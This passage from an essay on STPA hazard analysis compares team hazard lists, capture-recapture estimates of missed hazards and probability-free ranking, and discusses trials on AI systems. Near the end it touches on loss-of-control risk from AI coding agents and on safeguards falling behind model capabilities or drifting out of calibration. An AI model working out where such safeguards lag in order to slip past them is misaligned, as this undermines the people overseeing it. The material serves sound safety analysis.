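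The best study of separate teams working on one system is *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006), which compared two contractors competing to supply equipment for a military vehicle to the British Ministry of Defence. Both had the same user requirements and safety standard, similarly qualified staff, and almost equal time budgets for the early safety work. They used checklists, past experience and hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) rather than STPA. In a HAZOP, a team asks how a system could deviate from its design.

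| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by team 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by team 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in total | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated number, including those nobody found | 67.5 | 46.9 |

Midway through, two teams of experienced professionals had fewer than half of their hazards in common. One team had overlooked excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, both ordinary hazards. Some of the differences came from the teams' designs and some from wording. For example, one team listed "human error" where the other listed three specific problems, including inadequate training. Agreement was much better at the end, but a different auditor matched the lists that time, which may explain part of the improvement.

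The last row of the table uses a method that biologists use to count wild animals. They tag some animals, release them, and see what share of the next catch has tags. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of hazards that the two teams found, and *N*₁₂ is the number they both found, the estimated total is

*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

At the midpoint, the formula gives an estimated total of 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards, so about 11 or 12 were on neither list. For the car-braking study, it gives 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards, eight of which neither Sulaman nor Beer found.

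The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the braking study, FMEA and STPA also direct analysts to different hazards, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. The estimate is still useful as a warning. If two small teams at the hospital listed unsafe control actions separately and the lists had only a third of the actions in common, it would be too early to start writing requirements.

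Researchers disagree about how much it helps to combine the lists. Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* studied a risk assessment method other than STPA. Individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their results. Experts also thought that some of the apparent false alarms might be real risks. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as correct findings. This is a serious problem after an accident, because a false cause can lead to the wrong remedy. Pooling makes more sense for STPA when it is used before an accident, because a false alarm takes some time to review, while a missed hazard may lead to a death.

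This evidence also shows the limits of defending STPA on the grounds that it makes judgements auditable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* states that its system boundary is drawn around the AI developer and excludes losses to society as a whole. A reader who disagrees can see that decision and redo the analysis. But nobody can inspect a decision that the analysts didn't know they were making, such as leaving out a controller they never thought of. To find such omissions, someone has to analyse the system again without seeing the first result, and few organisations pay for that.

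### Trials on AI systems

The evidence that people can carry out an STPA on AI systems is stronger than the evidence that it catches most of the hazards. Rismani and colleagues found that its main concepts and steps worked for all three of their systems, with some adaptation, and they revised the wording of the PHASE guideline after a pilot study. They chose the systems partly because they could work closely with the developers, and an analyst without that access would have a harder time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* excluded fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA on theoretical grounds, so its results can't show what those methods would have missed.

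*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) reports a trial at the Aerospace Corporation, a company that works on space systems. Its managers write weekly reports about their customers. The company's tool uses one language model to pick out bad news in these reports and another to find similar problems affecting several customers. People then review those problems. The losses include missing such a problem and exposing customers' data.

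The analysis covered 13 control loops and led to more than 100 proposed safeguards, including monitoring for changes in the input data and instructions that encourage managers to report bad news. The instructions are a good result for STPA, because testing the language models alone would not reveal that managers were leaving problems out of their reports.

Crombie and Byrne count 155 loss scenarios, but they produced 39 of these by writing three for each control loop, so the number partly reflects the template. Some details are also wrong. One constraint is linked to the hazard of missing too many problems, but it sets a target for the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless reports that the tool correctly ignores. A tool that ignored every report would score 100%. Another constraint covers the detection rate, so the analysis still addresses the hazard. Crombie and Byrne did not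 try a second method on the tool, and they give no figures on whether the tool missed fewer problems after the analysis.

### Ranking hazards without probabilities

STPA gives no probabilities to help a company with 155 scenarios and 100 safeguards decide what to do first. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system that adjusts to the patient's movements, lists this as a limitation and calls STPA "a hazard analysis not a risk assessment". The team ranked its scenarios by how interesting they were to the local department, based mainly on recent experience and on where existing safeguards seemed weak. Recent experience is a poor guide to accidents that haven't happened yet, and the researchers admit that their ranking was subjective.

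Leveson and Thomas reply that people, like software, don't fail at random in a stable pattern, so probabilities don't suit people either. Their handbook also describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The example shows that a precise figure can be badly wrong, but a company that rejects such figures still needs another way to set priorities.

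FMEA instead gives each hazard a score. In the braking study, Beer rated each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three numbers. The failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The attack scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, because Beer put its probability at 0.01%. Sulaman and colleagues rightly consider this score misleading, since an attacker chooses when to strike and may do so because nobody is prepared.

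STPA allows ranking by severity alone if stakeholders rank their losses. This avoids guessing at probabilities, but severity is also a judgement. Caseley and colleagues found that the two contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of their 35 shared hazards. In two cases, one team called a hazard negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Investigating the differences often revealed a good explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

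Engineers working on digital controls for US nuclear plants have combined STPA with fault trees so that the plants' risk assessments can include software hazards. This helps show how a software error and a broken pump could combine. But to calculate a probability from the tree, someone still has to estimate how often the software will do the wrong thing.

According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control over AI is harder to quantify than the criminal use of AI in cyberattacks. Researchers have estimated probabilities for such attacks, where they have a standard list of attack steps and decades of data. For loss of control, they have no such list and no catastrophic precedent, and tests of how readily models misbehave are still immature.

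The hospital has both kinds of risk. It can estimate missed cases from the model's measured detection rate, but it has no comparable figure for how often the committee will approve an update without testing it. The hospital could reasonably rank hazards by the severity of the loss first, use measured rates where they exist, and write "unknown" elsewhere. A made-up number could push a serious hazard to the bottom of the list.

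### Models whose behaviour nobody specified

Critics can also object that engineers developed STPA for systems like aircraft brakes, whose designers can write down what each part should do, and that nobody does this for a learned model. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection. People agree on what counts as unsafe in the technologies STPA has traditionally analyzed, they note, whereas an AI system's capabilities can be uncertain and people dispute its harms.

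The lack of a specification for an AI model may not prevent the analysis, because STPA has always included people, such as pilots and nurses, who have no specification either. An analyst doesn't need to know how a nurse thinks to ask what happens if the nurse doesn't order a test, and can ask the same about a model that doesn't send an alert. The comparison is weaker for loss scenarios, because analysts have long experience of how tired or distracted people go wrong but much less experience with large models, which can fail at a task in ways that no person would.

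Analysts have tried to limit what the model does instead of specifying how it works. Crombie and Byrne set targets for error rates and required monitoring of the input data. This approach suits a tool with one job, where someone can define and count errors.

For coding agents inside an AI company, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* defines one hazard as safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. One constraint requires the safeguards to match or exceed those capabilities at all times, and another covers the response if they fall short. With this wording, the analysts don't have to predict what the model will be able to do. But someone still has to measure those capabilities, and if the tests miss one, the company will believe it is meeting the constraint when it isn't.

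The same researchers supplemented STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to find hazards in the ordinary variation of daily work, where no single control action is clearly wrong. Their FRAM analysis suggested that routine variation could gradually make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent of each other. An STPA could include this as a scenario if somebody thought of it, but its four types of unsafe control action direct attention to particular commands. For example, if a reviewer approves code slightly faster each week, each approval may still look safe.
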